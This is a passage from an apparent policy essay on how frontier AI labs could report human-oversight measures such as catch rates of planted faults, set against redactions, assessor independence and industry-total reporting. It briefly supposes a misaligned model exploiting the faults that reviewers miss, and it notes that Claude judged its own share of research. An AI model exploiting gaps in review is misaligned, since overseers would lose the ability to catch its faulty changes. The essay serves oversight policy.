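Companies can already share information privately with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body that works with industry on a voluntary basis. Toner and colleagues suggest that the government could make disclosure compulsory under existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, or new ones. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic to obtain METR's full assessment. A subpoena could recover what the company redacted, but it would produce only one set of documents, and an indicator is useful only if it is measured repeatedly.

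Some CSET workshop participants with government experience thought compulsory reporting could backfire. Labs already share information informally, and a legal duty might give their lawyers more say over what officials hear. A fixed list of measures could also go out of date. These are good arguments against writing a long list into a statute, but they are weaker against requiring labs to report a short list of figures, which an agency could revise each year, because officials could still ask informally about everything else.

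Employees are another source of information, but most whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct. An engineer who sees colleagues approving training code without reading it may have no violation to report. Toner and colleagues think SB 53's protections, which are designed for employees of frontier labs, could help.

### Would the figures be comparable?

Requiring every lab to publish something about human oversight might not let outsiders compare them, because the figures labs have reported so far can't be converted into one another. Anthropic has reported the average number of interventions in a session, OpenAI the share of long successful tasks with at least one intervention, and Google DeepMind the share of code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute.

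Two labs' results may not be comparable even if they use the same name for a measure. If one lab catches 90% of its planted faults and another catches 60%, the second may still have better reviewers if its faults are harder to find. An outside body could write a common set of faults, but the labs' codebases differ, so the most reliable comparison would still be between a lab's current results and its past ones. For that comparison, it matters more that a lab keeps its definition of the measure fixed than that the definition matches other labs'.

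AI systems also help produce the figures. Claude judged how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis, so those models probably contributed to METR's outside assessment too. This may not have biased the results, and blind human ratings of a random sample would test whether it did.

### Is secrecy a good reason to withhold them?

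Anthropic's case for redaction is reasonable where the evidence describes how to train better models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. That argument applies much less to a catch rate, the share of planted faults that reviewers find, because a competitor who learned that Anthropic's rate was, say, 70% would learn almost nothing about building a model.

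A lab might still hesitate to publish which faults its reviewers miss, since an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit them. It could publish the rate at which reviewers miss faults and share the examples only with assessors. Embarrassment may be the stronger motive for secrecy, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the rate from a regulator.

METR's other work suggests that heavy redaction can be avoided. In early 2026 it ran a pilot on the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no company's redactions removed information important to the report's conclusions. The labs may have had less to hide because the pilot's subject was closer to oversight than the pace of research is.

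OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for an exploitable flaw in a monitor, but less sense for a falling rate of human review, where it would mainly postpone the warning.

### Can an assessor that needs access be independent?

SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. In the 2026 assessment, one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

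Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR partly addresses this by refusing payment, but an assessor that needs a lab's permission to work still depends on that lab. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's risk reporting, which is the best reply to the charge that it would go easy on the company. In May 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) also noted how heavily the report relied on evidence the public couldn't see. METR then disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and publicised the redactions. This record is good evidence that METR will criticise what it sees, but it doesn't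 prevent a lab from narrowing what METR may look at.

Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. A government could give assessors similar standing by letting an agency choose them, set the questions and guarantee their access for a fixed period. They would still need technical help from the lab's staff, but the lab couldn't remove them over a critical finding.

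### Confidential reports and industry totals

Chemical companies have already had to decide what to tell the public. Under the four tiers that followed Texas City, they publish counts of serious and lesser releases but keep most early-warning measures private. Toner and colleagues suggest a comparable division for AI research, with detailed reports to government and more general ones to the public. Applied to human checks, it might look like this:

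| Who receives it | What a lab could report | Why at this level |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Serious faults that escaped review, with the dates they began and the dates someone found them | Outsiders can compare the list with incidents they learn about elsewhere |
| The public, as an industry total | Planted faults caught, and high-risk changes that nobody read | It shows a general trend without ranking the labs |
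| A government agency, in confidence | The same figures for each lab, and how it responded to bad readings | The agency can see which lab is declining |
| An assessor on site | The original records, with a sample that the assessor chooses | Someone can recompute the figures |

Industry totals protect individual labs, but they can hide the lab that most needs attention. Suppose four labs each plant 100 faults a quarter and catch 80 of them, for an overall rate of 80%. In the next quarter, three of the labs catch 85 each and the fourth catches 61. The overall rate barely changes, to 79%, although the fourth lab now misses almost twice as many faults as before. An agency with each lab's figures would notice the drop.

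The total also gives each lab some information about the others. One of the three improving labs could subtract its own 85 and learn that the other three caught 231 between them, but not which of them had slipped. If the total covered only two labs, each could work out the other's figure. METR (2025) planned to combine its assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry, and its 2026 pilot with four companies shows that enough companies may be willing to take part.

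A chemical company that leaves an explosion or evacuation out of its public count risks exposure, because neighbours notice such events. But people outside an AI lab wouldn't notice a flawed change to its training code, and the lab that looks least carefully will have the fewest flaws to report. Someone with access to the records would therefore have to check both the public counts of escaped faults and the confidential catch rates needed to interpret them.
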